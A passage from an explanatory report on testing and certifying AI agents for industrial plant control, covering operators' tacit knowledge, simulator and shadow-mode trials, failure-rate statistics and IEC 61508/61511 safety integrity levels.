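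A safety gate then combines these estimates. When the risk is low, the system may help with minor screen navigation. When the operator is overloaded or an error is likely, it can only suggest an action and explain the risk, and the operator has to approve it. This keeps the decision with a person, but it asks operators for approval when they have the least attention to spare. In the case study, the system rated one operator's mental workload at 100 out of 100 and two colleagues' workloads at 70 and 80. Sending the request to a less busy colleague might work better.

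The researchers tested the system on a reactor simulator, using shutdown test procedures. They recruited three graduate students in nuclear science, trained them and rewarded them for speed. The predicted completion times closely matched the recorded cursor movements, and questionnaires supported the workload estimates. However, the paper later refers to six participants. Six may be the right number, because three people working for 20 to 40 minutes each could not have produced the three hours of data it reports.

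The sample is very small, and students are a poor substitute for experienced crews. The measurements show how well the system predicted operators' actions, but not whether operators made fewer mistakes or recovered faster with its help. One sequence of screens required 11 actions in a row, and guidance there could plausibly save time and prevent slips. But the part that estimates the chance of error takes up to 150 seconds, which on the column is half the time before the drum is full.

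## What experienced operators know that an agent does not

An operator who takes over from an agent brings knowledge that the procedures leave out. Much of it is tacit, meaning that experienced operators use it but have not written it down and often cannot fully state it. Woods and Hollnagel, who study how people work with complex machines, describe how researchers watched nuclear operators deal with faults in a full-scale training simulator the year after the Three Mile Island accident. In several sessions, one operator went to check the reactor displays, and the researchers could not tell how he knew to look there. When they asked, the operators gave only vague answers.

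Mechanical counters showed the position of the reactor's control rods and clicked as the rods moved. The operators had learned to notice unexpected clicks, which prompted them to look at the counters. An agent would receive the rod positions as numbers and would not need the clicks, but something would still have to make it look at those numbers at the right moment.

### Six kinds of tacit knowledge

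Field operators learn a lot about a plant through their senses. Annette Kluge (2014), in *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, describes a typical refinery shift as a shift leader, a console operator and two to five field operators. The field operators act as "human sensors" who check whether the instruments are right and are the first to reach a fault. *Recommendations for Developing Nuclear Power Plant Field Operators' Visual Inspection Rounds* (2025) describes a similar purpose for daily rounds at nuclear plants. At the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984, workers noticed a toxic gas leak because their eyes began to water, about an hour before the release that killed thousands of people. On the distillation column, a field operator might hear pump B rattling as if it were full of gravel, which suggests that vapour bubbles are forming and collapsing inside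 it. The control system would show only that the motor was running.

Experience also teaches operators which instruments give misleading readings. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, three instruments that should have shown the same water level sometimes differed by a foot or more, according to *How Accurate Are The Instruments in Nuclear Reactors*, an interview published by the campaign group Fairewinds. An agent can easily detect such a disagreement, but someone who has watched the instruments for years may also know which one drifts and under what conditions.

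Real units differ from their drawings, sometimes for years. At the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant, a cooling-water valve lacked the safety-grade power supply that the original design required, and nobody noticed for 17 years, according to a course reading from MIT OpenCourseWare. Crews are more likely to know about differences that affect their daily work. Kluge mentions that summer heat warms equipment and that the sulphur content of crude oil varies by field. An operator who has run a unit through several summers knows how it behaves on a hot day, which its drawings don't show.

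Timing is harder to write down because it varies with conditions. As Kluge points out, an operator's action may have no visible effect for seconds or minutes, so the operator has to know how long to wait before deciding that it has failed. On the Draugen oil platform off Norway, the control-system supplier ABB used the operators' specifications to build a model that predicts how a change in one pump's speed will affect related trip signals ten minutes later. The column's procedure allows two minutes for the reflux to recover. If recovery takes three minutes when the drum is low, an agent that follows the text will cut the steam just before the reflux would have recovered on its own.

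Operators also know whom to call and what to ask. When they notice something odd on the screen, they may phone a colleague outside and send them to check a particular component. To ask a good question, they need some idea of what might be wrong. An operator who suspects a fault in pump B, for example, might ask how it sounds, because a colleague asked only whether it is running will say yes even if it is rattling. Kluge also describes an open Canadian nuclear control room where the operators of four reactors can see each other's panels and alarms, so they know what is happening on the other units without asking.

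Experienced people also recognise when a procedure does not fit, as the nuclear crews did when they treated a falling pressure as "stable" because their own cooling had caused it. Carvalho (2006) cites several field studies in which skilled staff consistently used strategies other than the prescribed ones. Some people call these strategies routine violations, and others call them innovation. They can be either, depending on whether the operator understands why the rule exists.

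### How operators monitor a plant that is running normally

Operators build up much of this knowledge during normal operation, when a control room can look idle. Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns observed and interviewed nuclear operators at two Canadian plants to learn what they do during these hours. One plant had older analogue instruments and the other had slightly more computer technology. The researchers looked for techniques that no document described.

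*There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* (2000) reports that operators have to pick out the changes that matter from the many on the panel that do not, and then follow them up. It concludes that monitoring is closer to solving a problem than to watching a quiet panel for a faint sign of trouble.

The operators also adapted the control room to help themselves. They reduced meaningless changes on the displays, made important readings stand out and created signals the designers had not provided. In *Finishing the Interface Design*, Roth uses the title phrase to describe this work. For example, an operator worried about a slow leak in the reflux drum might move the low-level alarm to just below the current level so that it would sound early. An agent that read the alarm settings the next day would find an unusual limit with no explanation.

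Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001), in *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain*, repeated the observations in a newer, computer-based control room, where they watched 11 operators for about 88 hours. These operators used many of the same strategies but carried them out differently, so computer displays had not made the strategies unnecessary. Studies of this kind cannot show how many faults the operators would have missed without these strategies.

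The results suggest that an agent needs more than access to every reading. Kluge cites control systems with 1,000 detailed displays and 20 overviews. An agent could read all of them, but its software would still have to decide which changes justify calling the model, and the nuclear operators found that kind of decision difficult.

### Deciding by recognition

Experienced people often make decisions without comparing options. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about difficult fires and found that in most cases they had considered only one course of action. They recognised the situation as a familiar type, so they knew what to do, what to watch and what to expect. When they had time, they imagined carrying out the action and changed it if they foresaw a problem.

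An operator who sees the reflux flow drop to zero and the drum level start to rise may recognise a pump trip at once. The operator imagines starting pump B, remembers that the reflux valve is now wide open, and closes it first. The operator also expects the flow to recover. If it does not, the situation was probably not an ordinary pump trip, and the operator has to think again. These expectations make quick recognition reasonably safe, because the operator can tell early if the first judgement was wrong.

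*Cognitive Skill Training for Nuclear Power Plant Operational Decision Making* (Mumaw, Swatzler and colleagues, 1994) divides an operator's decision into six processes: monitoring, interpreting the plant's state, working out the implications, planning, acting and using feedback. The simplest decisions follow a rule and need only part of this sequence, while unfamiliar ones need much more of it. The paper's review of earlier studies suggests crews interpret the situation themselves even when they have a procedure. They use this interpretation to anticipate other instrument readings and may consider an action's side effects before taking it.

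A language model can also produce a plausible response immediately, but it draws mainly on text about many plants. An operator has worked on one unit and repeatedly seen whether a guess was right. The model's training text may cover the fact that reflux usually recovers soon after a standby pump starts, but not how long recovery takes on this column.

### Three reasons an agent lacks this knowledge

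Some knowledge is missing because nobody ever recorded it. Some exists in records the agent cannot reach or use, and some depends on being at the plant. Each obstacle needs a different remedy:

| Obstacle | Example on the column | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No record exists | Reflux takes three minutes to recover when the drum is low | Interview operators about past incidents |
| The agent cannot reach or use the record | The control system's log shows how crews started pump B last year | Analyse the log and connect the agent to other site records |
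| The knowledge depends on senses or presence | Pump B is rattling | Add sensors, or have the agent ask a field operator |

An engineer can easily choose the wrong way to supply knowledge an agent lacks, such as adding a vibration sensor when the agent needs to know why a crew waits three minutes, or interviewing operators when it needs to know how pump B sounds tonight.

### Interviews about past incidents

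People find it hard to answer general questions such as "How do you know when something is wrong?" Klein and his colleagues therefore developed an interview method based on real incidents. The interviewer asks an experienced person to describe one difficult event, reconstructs the order of events, and goes back over each decision. The questions cover what the person noticed, what they expected and what a beginner would have missed.

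Klein has since worked with petrochemical operators. ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* describes a field study of eight panel operators. The study led the researchers to expand their definition of a mental model, a person's picture of how a system works, to include how the system fails and how operators work around its failures. Plant manuals usually explain the intended operation much better than either of these, so both are good subjects for an interviewer.

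Some of the best evidence that such interviews uncover new knowledge comes from hospital nurses who cared for premature babies. In interviews that Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter reported in 1993, the nurses described signs of infection that did not appear in the medical literature of the time. But the nurses passed their knowledge to other people, and no published plant test appears to have measured whether an agent would make better decisions with notes from such interviews.

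As the clicking counters show, operators cannot report a cue they do not know they are using, so researchers also have to watch them work. Memory is unreliable too, and someone who knows how an incident ended may remember the early signs as clearer than they were.

### What operators' logged actions reveal

Control systems already record much of what operators do, including when they open or close valves, change setpoints or override a system. Tan, Schmidt and colleagues, most of them at ABB, describe Augmented Operator, a set of tools that learns from these records. ABB began the project in 2020 with OKEA, which operates Draugen. Software searches the records for sequences of actions that recur in similar situations, such as the response to an alarm or the start-up of a pump, and turns them into workflow documents for other operators.

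The software also extracts reaction times and the waiting times between actions, which could capture some of the timing knowledge that procedures omit. If experienced operators usually wait three minutes after starting pump B before doing anything else, the log will contain that interval even if nobody has ever mentioned it.

An operator can then test a proposed action in simulation before using it. Tan and colleagues explain that simulators of moderately complex processes run only five to ten times faster than the plant. If the process takes an hour to settle, each test takes 6 to 12 minutes, which is too slow for comparing several options. ABB therefore trained a neural network to predict the plant's response directly, as in the Draugen pump-speed model.

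Another tool searches for past events that resemble the current one and answers questions about written reports. ABB tried it on cases at Draugen in which operators had restarted a pump several times after it tripped. The search found similar trips, and service reports from earlier years pointed to low suction pressure as the cause.

This example also shows why copying logged actions can be risky. The log recorded repeated restarts that did not cure the fault. A program that learned only the most common response would have learned to restart the pump, which is also the wrong response to a blocked suction line on the column. The reason was in the service reports but not in the log. A log also omits phone calls, glances at another screen and decisions to leave something alone, so a three-minute gap might mean that the operator was waiting for the flow to recover or was busy elsewhere.

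Tan and colleagues present the Draugen work as a success in a real industrial setting. They describe tests on the platform's data but do not report error rates for the predictions or compare operators with and without the tools. The work shows that software can extract sequences and past cases from plant records, but it does not show whether crews or agents handle faults better as a result.

### More documents did not reliably help

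Vyas and Mercangöz reran six failed OperAItor scenarios with an operating manual and process descriptions, which brought no consistent benefit. This was a small test of whether an agent that lacks documented knowledge does better when given the documents.

Some versions of the test also gave the model access to the plant's knowledge graph, a database of 680 items and 1,157 links that connects equipment to its alarms and interlocks, and faults to their symptoms and possible remedies. Depending on the version, zero to four of 12 runs with the graph avoided a plant stop, compared with none of the eight runs without it.

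Vyas and Mercangöz warn against treating these figures as a matched comparison because the numbers of runs differ. Even the best result is weak evidence that the graph helps. If the graph made no difference, four successes in these 20 runs would all fall among the 12 runs with the graph about one time in ten. Choosing the best of several versions makes a lucky result more likely.

The choice of scenarios also limits how far the test's results apply to documents in general. The agent had already failed in all six, so the test probably left out cases where a manual could easily have helped. If some of the six involved the loss of condenser cooling, there may have been no effective response to include in the manual. Both models were small, and the added text described how the plant works, which is different from what a crew learns by running it.

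Missing facts only partly explain the models' mistakes, since the models had the drum level when they asked for more reflux from a draining drum. An experienced operator would see at once that more reflux empties the drum faster. Nobody has published a comparison with human operators on these scenarios, although Vyas and Mercangöz say their software allows one. If operators saved the plant in cases where the agents failed, the operators' explanations would show what the manual had left out.

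Showing a relationship directly may work better than adding text. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues tested this with licensed nuclear operators on a full-scale simulator in *Providing Operator Support During Monitoring for Unanticipated Events Through Ecological Interface Design*. An ecological display shows physical relationships, such as whether the flow into a vessel matches the flow out, while a conventional mimic display copies the layout of the pipes. The ecological displays helped operators markedly when they were monitoring for unanticipated events, but made no difference to other tasks. This result applies to people, but the product-grade errors in Alhazmi's study suggest that language models can also miss a comparison that nobody has calculated for them.

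### Sensors and field staff

Added sensors can replace some of a field operator's observations. Vibration monitors are already common on large pumps and compressors, and cameras and microphones can cover places people seldom go. Staff at Duke Energy's Brunswick nuclear plant in North Carolina once thought of robots and remote monitoring only as tools for radiation protection. *Ratliff and Harris*, an American Nuclear Society article, reports that engineering, maintenance and operations teams now rely on them too.

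That is good evidence that the equipment is useful to people, but an agent would also need to know what a healthy pump sounds like and which changes matter. A sensor measures only what its designers thought to measure, whereas a person on a round may notice a puddle, a missing bolt or an unusual smell without being told to look for it. Each new sensor can also fail or raise false alarms.

The other remedy is for the agent to ask someone. A report from the field can be valuable, as the phone call was for four crews in the hidden-leak exercise. But an instructor made that call, and a real worker might not have had the same clue to offer.

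To use field staff well, an agent would have to ask early and choose its questions carefully. If a field operator needs three minutes to reach pump B and the agent asks two minutes after pump A stops, the answer will arrive just as the drum becomes full. The agent should also ask for an observation before suggesting an explanation. Someone who hears "Please confirm that the suction valve is open" may glance at the handle and agree, while "What position is the suction valve in?" makes them look. This remedy works only as long as the site keeps field operators with enough experience to recognise what is unusual.

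### When experience is wrong

Experience can also teach people to ignore a real danger. At Bhopal, workers were used to small leaks, and on the night of the disaster, according to later accounts, they planned to deal with a leak after a tea break. The pressure in the storage tank had risen, but two senior employees reportedly assumed that the instrument was faulty. Knowing that instruments are often wrong is useful on most days, but here it helped people dismiss a correct reading. If engineers gave an agent such habits from interviews or logs, it could repeat the same mistake on every shift.

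In 2009, Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was much more sceptical of intuition, agreed that it deserves trust only when the situation contains regular patterns and the person has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. Both conditions hold for everyday matters such as how quickly a level recovers or which meter drifts, but operators seldom get such practice with rare emergencies. Engineers should therefore take an operator's estimate of the recovery time seriously, but check the operator's belief that a protective step is unnecessary against a simulation or the reason for the rule.

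Experience is also becoming scarcer as long-serving operators retire. Tan and colleagues note that experts probably know what to do in most situations, while novices may find even routine ones difficult. A site with many new operators should compare an agent with the crew it will have on a night shift, which may not include anyone with 30 years on the unit. It is also urgent to interview experienced operators before they retire, because their knowledge is much harder to obtain afterward.

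The agent's lack of senses is also a smaller disadvantage than it first appears, because a console operator works mainly from screens too, often in a room without a view of the plant. Kluge ranks nuclear power as the least visible of the main process industries, followed by petrochemicals, while some steelworkers can see the molten metal from their control room. An operator who also cannot hear pump B depends on the same instruments and phone as the agent, but one who has walked the unit many times will probably ask better questions.

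Agents have a clearer advantage in how much they can read. The engineers who found the error at Vermont Yankee decided to check their system after reading an inspection report about a problem with the same kind of system at the Monticello plant in Minnesota. Few operators have time to read other plants' reports and compare each one with their own drawings, but an agent could do it continuously. It could then give the field operator a short list of valves to inspect.

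## How these systems are tested before and during use

An agent's knowledge from documents is the easiest thing to test, because the test requires only questions and answers. To test whether the agent can run a plant, developers can replay past events to it, let it control a simulated plant, connect it to a working plant without letting it control anything, and finally give it control of a few valves or setpoints. Each of these tests is more realistic than the one before, and a failure has more serious consequences.

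### An examination for reactor operators

Anyone who operates a US power reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Until 2021, candidates had to pass a separate exam on engineering fundamentals, with 50 multiple-choice questions on plant components, reactor theory and thermodynamics. The pass mark was 80 per cent, and examiners did not round up.

In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) gave 14 of these exam papers to Gemma 4 31B, an open model that reads text and images and runs on a single workstation. They chose it because many nuclear sites cannot send plant documents to an outside company. The exam papers came from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021, seven for each of the two main types of US reactor, and contained 697 usable questions.

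The researchers tested the model as released and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow subject. They fine-tuned it on 3,577 other questions from the regulator's question banks, with worked explanations from a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash. In some versions, software also searched government engineering handbooks and added relevant passages to the prompt.

| Version of the model | Correct (per cent) | Papers passed (of 14) |
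|---|---|---|
| As released | 51.9 | 0 |
| As released, with handbook passages | 62.3–64.6 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | 75.6 | 4 |
| Fine-tuned, with handbook passages | 77.6–79.8 | 5–8 |
| Fine-tuned on questions that included handbook passages | 75.5–77.5 | 4–5 |

The ranges come from two ways of dividing the handbooks into passages. The best version averaged just below the pass mark. A candidate at that level would pass about half of such exams, depending on the questions, so eight passes out of 14 is roughly the expected result. Hwang and colleagues accept that nobody would call a person with this record reliably qualified.

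Fine-tuning also left weak spots that the average score doesn't show. On one 2015 exam paper, the best version scored 68 per cent, 11 points below its average for that type of reactor. The original model was less than four points below its own average on the same paper, so the researchers suspect that the training questions left out some of the paper's topics. Combining fine-tuning with handbook passages raised accuracy on text-only questions from 47 to 83 per cent but lowered it on questions with a diagram from 71 to 68. An agent that has to read piping drawings needs to understand diagrams at least as much as it needs to understand text.

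The benchmark covers one fairly small model, so it does not show how the strongest current models would score. It also has no questions on emergency procedures or on any particular plant. A test like this can rule out an agent that lacks basic engineering knowledge, but it cannot show that an agent will use that knowledge at the right moment.

### What human candidates also have to pass

Human candidates take a further written examination about their own plant and an operating test in which they demonstrate their skills. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* describes the operating test in detail. A candidate for a reactor operator's licence performs 15 set tasks: four administrative, eight on control-room systems and three out in the plant.

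In four to six of the 11 system tasks, the normal method does not work. The candidate has to notice this, work out what is wrong and switch to another path in the procedures. On the distillation column, an examiner could test this by making pump B fail to start at step 4. At least one task in the plant has to involve an emergency or abnormal condition. In the plant, candidates explain what they would do instead of operating the real equipment. For example, they say which way they would turn a handwheel and how they would know that the valve had closed.

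Candidates then run a simulated plant in teams of up to three. A typical scenario has two to four abnormal events, one or two major disturbances, and one or two further malfunctions after the crew has started the emergency procedures. The examiners decide beforehand which actions are critical and by when each must be taken. The NRC's example of a bad standard is "start the pump if pressure falls below 1,400 psi", because a candidate who waited until the pressure reached zero would still meet it. A test of an agent has the same weakness if it records only that pump B started, because the drum may already have been full.

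NRC's *§ 55.45 Operating tests* lists 13 abilities from which examiners draw a sample, including working within the control-room team while keeping to the plant's procedures and licence limits. Before applying, a trainee must perform at least five significant control manipulations on the plant or its simulator, according to the regulations on FindLaw.

The federal rules in eCFR also require the simulator to respond as the plant would in normal, transient and accident conditions. Most simulators in the agent tests described so far do not model an actual plant, so nobody could check them this way.

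### Replaying past events

In a replay, software feeds the agent readings and alarms recorded at a plant, and engineers compare its proposals with what the crew did. The recordings contain real noise, chattering alarms and confusing equipment names, which simulators often leave out. Engineers could also easily measure unnecessary interventions by replaying a quiet month and counting how often the agent proposed a change. The models in Alhazmi's trial acted in 42 of the 60 episodes that required no action, so this count would be useful before giving an agent authority.

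A replay becomes much less informative once the agent and the crew choose differently. Suppose the crew cut the steam after pump A tripped, but the agent proposes starting pump B. The later readings come from a column without steam, so they cannot show whether starting pump B would have restored the reflux. The crew's choice is also sometimes wrong. On the Draugen platform, for example, the log recorded repeated pump restarts that did not fix the fault.

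Famous accidents also make poor test cases because accounts of them, such as those of Three Mile Island and Milford Haven, are almost certainly in the models' training text, so an agent could name the stuck valve from memory. A site's own unpublished incidents are a better test.

### Simulation with injected faults

A simulator can show how the plant would react to whatever action the agent chooses. Engineers inject a fault, let the agent respond and watch the effect on the simulated plant. They can use faults that would wreck real equipment, and they can test a different controller on the same fault, as Alhazmi did with the rule table.

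Alhazmi's study has other features worth copying. A digital fingerprint of the scenarios and the prompt would reveal any later change to them. The published results include every episode, and the software stored every model response so that others can reproduce the trial exactly. However, because a rerun uses these stored responses, it cannot show whether the model would choose the same actions again.

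A simulated plant contains only the physics and faults that its designers gave it. Alhazmi notes that no published study of this kind of control has measured the gap between simulation and reality.

### What a run without failures proves

Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort completed all 39 of Alhazmi's episodes without a trip. A short calculation shows how high its failure rate could still be. If an agent fails in a fraction p of independent trials, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

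p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An agent with a higher failure rate than this would have failed at least once in more than 95 per cent of such tests. The formula gives these limits:

| Independent trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45 |
| 13 | 21 |
| 15 | 18 |
| 29 | just under 10 |
| 39 | 7.4 |
| 299 | just under 1 |
| about 3,000 | 0.1 |

For larger numbers of trials (n), the limit is about 3/n. An agent needs 299 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 per cent, or 473 trials if it fails once.

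If Alhazmi's episodes were independent, the limit for Sonnet 5 would be 7.4 per cent over all 39 and 18 per cent over the 15 safety-critical ones. But they were not independent, because they were 13 scenarios, each run with three patterns of measurement noise. On the column, this would be like tripping pump A three times with the same half-full drum and healthy pump B, changing only the noise in the level reading. An agent would probably succeed all three times or fail all three times, depending on whether it understood the event.

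Real pump trips differ in more important ways. The drum may be nearly empty, pump B may be dismantled in the workshop, or the cooling water may be warm after a week of hot weather. Alhazmi also set the severity of each scenario so that, without an agent, the plant's behaviour fell into the same class under all three noise patterns. This left the noise little chance to change the outcome.

The repeats still have some value because a model's answers vary from run to run. Sonnet 5 at low effort tripped the plant in only one of its three attempts at the scenario with high production. Statisticians allow for partial overlap by calculating an effective number of trials:

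n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of repeats of each scenario, and r is the correlation between their results, from 0 for independent repeats to 1 for identical ones. If r were 0.5, the 39 episodes would count as 19.5 independent trials, and the upper limit would rise to about 14 per cent. If r were 1, they would count as 13 trials, with a limit of 21 per cent, and the safety-critical episodes would count as only five, with a limit of 45 per cent. Even five overstates the number of independent trials, since four of those five scenarios involved the same disturbance.

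For a larger test, devising 3,000 realistic events that differ in important ways would be much harder than paying to run them. At Alhazmi's average cost of $2.32 per episode for Sonnet 5 at high effort, 3,000 episodes would cost about $7,000. The limits also apply only to events like those in the test, so passing 3,000 tests with composition disturbances would not show how well an agent handles failed instruments.

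A human candidate's 15 tasks and few simulator scenarios would not prove a low failure rate by this method either. But examiners have decades of experience of how people fail, and a person who can recover from one pump trip can usually recover from a similar one. A language model's abilities are less even, as Gemma's results on diagrams suggest. Its weaknesses may also be shared by every site that uses it, whereas one operator's weakness affects one shift. These are good reasons to require more trials of an agent than of a person.

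### Running beside the operators

In the next test, often called shadow mode, the agent receives live data from a working plant but cannot act on it. Its proposals are logged, and engineers later compare them with what the crew did. This exposes problems that simulations tend to miss, such as late data, tags that point to the wrong instrument, and connections that slow down at busy times. It also shows how often the agent would have interrupted a plant that was running normally.

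*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a laboratory rig in which GPT-4o received live temperature, pressure, flow and electrical readings from a heated test loop and advised its operators, but took no action itself. At one point the power output was zero, although the electrical readings were 35.78 volts and 0.72 amps. From 31 measurements, the model concluded that the control rod was fully inserted and that no equipment had failed. It also warned the operators about impossible readings, such as negative flows. These few examples show that a model can interpret readings from real instruments, but plant operators would also need to know how many warnings were wrong and how many faults the model missed.

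Like a replay, shadow mode cannot show what an action would have done. Testers also have to decide whether the crew should see the agent's proposals. If the crew sees them, they may act on them, and the comparison with unaided operators is lost. Hiding the proposals avoids this problem, but someone has to decide beforehand what happens when the agent detects a danger that the crew has missed.

The larger problem is that serious upsets are rare. If a unit has four a year, collecting 29 would take more than seven years, and collecting 299 would take about 75. A model will probably not stay in use that long, since Anthropic released a successor to Sonnet 5 within months of Alhazmi's trial. Several plants could pool their results, but only if their agents, procedures and equipment were similar enough. Shadow mode therefore mainly tests agents on normal operation and minor disturbances, and most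 of the evidence on major faults still has to come from simulators.

### Limited authority at Fadhili

The control-system supplier Yokogawa moved its AI agents from a simulator to a working gas plant at Fadhili, Saudi Arabia. In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several of its "autonomous control AI agents" were running the plant's acid gas removal unit for the oil company Aramco. This kind of unit washes natural gas with a liquid called amine, which absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide. Steam then drives these gases out of the amine so it can be reused.

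Yokogawa's agents are reinforcement-learning controllers, not language models. The company first built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents on it and assessed their reliability. *AI agency*, an article in the trade magazine Engineer Live, reports that this assessment covered a wide range of process disturbances.

The agents then took over parts of the unit in three phases, ending with its core process. Yokogawa connected them through the plant's existing control system and left its safety functions and interlocks in place, so these could still act if an agent made a bad decision.

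Yokogawa reports that the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less power. It also reports that the process was more stable and needed much less manual intervention. These are the company's initial results, and a detailed evaluation was still under way when it announced them. Yokogawa does not say what baseline it used. Engineer Live repeats these figures, so it is not independent confirmation.

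The same kind of controller has been used for longer at a plant run by ENEOS Materials, a Japanese company. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that it operated two valves there for a year and has remained in routine use. This is also a supplier's account of its own product, but it suggests that such a controller can work on real equipment for a long period. No published test has shown this for a language-model agent.

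Fadhili is good evidence that the sequence of tests is practical, but weak evidence of how the agents handle faults, because neither Yokogawa nor Engineer Live reports how many abnormal situations the agents met, how often operators took over or how many trips there were. Yokogawa says its technology can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent", which is too vague to test. Because operators do less manual work, they may also get less practice, as Bainbridge warned.

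A language-model agent could follow the same path. It might start with authority to change one setpoint within a narrow range, where a mistake wastes some product and the operator can easily reverse it. Before the trial, staff should write down which results would justify giving the agent more authority and which would end the trial. Otherwise, they may mistake a few months without problems for proof of safety.

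### What a more convincing test would add

No published test of a plant agent includes everything that makes an upset difficult. Several include one part of it:

| Condition | Closest existing test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Combined faults | In OperAItor, half of the 20 scenarios combine two or three faults | Faults chosen by people who did not build the agent |
| False instruments | OperAItor includes a pressure sensor that reads 1.2 bar too low | Several wrong readings that support the same false explanation |
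| Outdated procedures | No closed-loop plant test appears to include one | The whole problem |
| Alarm floods | Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's telecom simulation has up to 103 alarms from one fault | Hundreds of alarms on a plant that the agent controls |
| Real-time delay | Vyas and Mercangöz's physical heaters kept running while the model worked | A whole plant with a fast fault |
| A simulator that differs from the plant | Alhazmi's forecasts did not include the real disturbance | Errors in the physics and in the estimated state of the plant |
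| Comparison with human crews | An early AI program faced the same emergency as two small teams of instructors | Regular crews and current agents |
| Retesting after updates | Alhazmi's fixed scenarios make this possible | Published results for successive versions |

An outside team should choose the faults used to test an agent. Its developers tend to test the faults they thought of while building it, and they may unintentionally prepare it for those faults. The outside team could keep its scenarios secret until the day of the test. It should also include cases in which the best response is to do nothing, call a person or shut the plant down, and give full credit for those choices.

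The testers could easily create an outdated procedure on the simulated column by connecting pump B to another unit without updating the procedure. A good agent would notice that the reflux was not recovering and would cut the steam in time. A better one would find the change in the shift log before starting the pump. The testers should leave the validator's rules out of date as well, because on a real site the same missed update would probably affect both.

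An alarm flood would test the software around the model as much as the model. When there are too many alarms, Alhazmi's software shortens its summary in a fixed order of priority. A large enough flood would show whether the shortening removes the one alarm that identifies the fault.

To include real delays, testers have to keep the simulated plant running while the agent computes its next action. Neither Vyas and Mercangöz in OperAItor nor Alhazmi did this. To include model errors, testers can run the plant on one simulator and the validator's forecasts on another with slightly wrong equipment sizes, valve behaviour or reaction rates. They can then increase the errors step by step and record how large they are when the validator starts to accept harmful actions. A site could compare that size with the mismatch it measures between its own plant and its simulator.

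Comparing an agent with people would require testing regular crews on the same simulator and scenarios. Roth and colleagues' nuclear exercises show that such a study is possible. The crews and the agent should have the same readings and documents, but the crews should also be able to send someone outside the control room, as they can in real life. Testing a third group, made up of crews advised by the agent, would be at least as useful, because most sites are likely to use agents that way first.

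A test result applies only to the version of the agent that was tested, and a newer model can do worse, as Claude 4.5 Sonnet's lower score on SOP-Bench showed. An agent should therefore repeat the full set of simulator tests before a site accepts any change to its model or prompt. The regulations on FindLaw also require repeat checks for human operators, who must perform some control manipulations every year and others every two years.

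If a site always uses the same test scenarios, developers will gradually adapt the agent to them. The NRC limits this problem for human candidates by restricting how many tasks examiners may reuse from the last two examinations. Testers could keep one fixed set of scenarios to compare each version of the agent with the last, and write a new set for every update.

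## What certification and regulation require

An agent could pass all of these tests and still not qualify for a safety certificate, because certifiers assess safety functions rather than a general ability to run a plant. A safety function is a specific action that makes or keeps the plant safe when a specific hazardous event threatens. An example for the distillation column is "shut off the reboiler steam within ten seconds if the pressure reaches its upper limit." An instruction to "handle upsets competently" would not count, because nobody could say exactly what a failure would be.

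The main standard for such functions is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers electrical and electronic safety equipment, including its software, in many industries, and IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants. Suppliers often pay an outside body to assess a component against IEC 61508. The consultancy Gofore (2025) explains that this is what "safety certification" usually means. Companies in other industries can then reuse the component.

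### Safety integrity levels

The standards express reliability as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protective measure fails when it is needed. Each safety integrity level (SIL) is a band of this probability:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduced by a factor of | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
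| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The table's last column applies to functions that act more than once a year or work continuously. A safety integrity level applies to the whole function, so in the plant example it would cover the column's pressure sensor, logic and steam valve together.

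Engineers can calculate the probability of failure on demand for parts that fail at random. If a valve develops hidden faults at a rate of λ per year and technicians test it every T years, a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, so the probability is about λT/2. For a valve that sticks once in 100 years and is tested yearly, that is about 0.005. Testing it twice a year would halve the probability.

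Software has no such failure rate, because a programming error is present from the start and has the same effect whenever the same conditions occur. IEC 61508 therefore grades the methods for specifying, writing, testing and modifying software, and requires stricter methods at higher integrity levels. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a new edition of the standard distinguishes more clearly between the integrity level a function needs and the "systematic capability" a component achieves, which reflects how well its developers guarded against built-in errors.

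### How IEC 61511 treats control systems and operators

IEC 61511 lets engineers program safety functions up to SIL 3 in restricted languages, such as diagrams of standard logic blocks. Anyone who uses a general-purpose programming language, as an agent's developers would, has to follow the software part of IEC 61508 instead.

A site can also count other measures as protection. Engineers list the layers that could stop a hazardous event and give each one a credit, the factor by which it reduces the risk. Under IEC 61511, they can give an ordinary control system a credit of at most 10, unless the site builds and manages it as a safety system. They usually give an operator's response to an alarm no more than 10, and only if the response is written down and the operator has time to carry it out.

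These factors can be multiplied only if the layers are independent. Suppose the operator and an automatic program on the column each fail to respond to high pressure one time in ten. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail one time in 100. But if half of each one's failures happen because the same pressure alarm does not sound, both will fail about five times in 100. IEC 61511 therefore also lets a site claim at most two layers within its ordinary control system for the same event, or one if the control system itself caused the problem.

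### An agent below an untouched safety instrumented system

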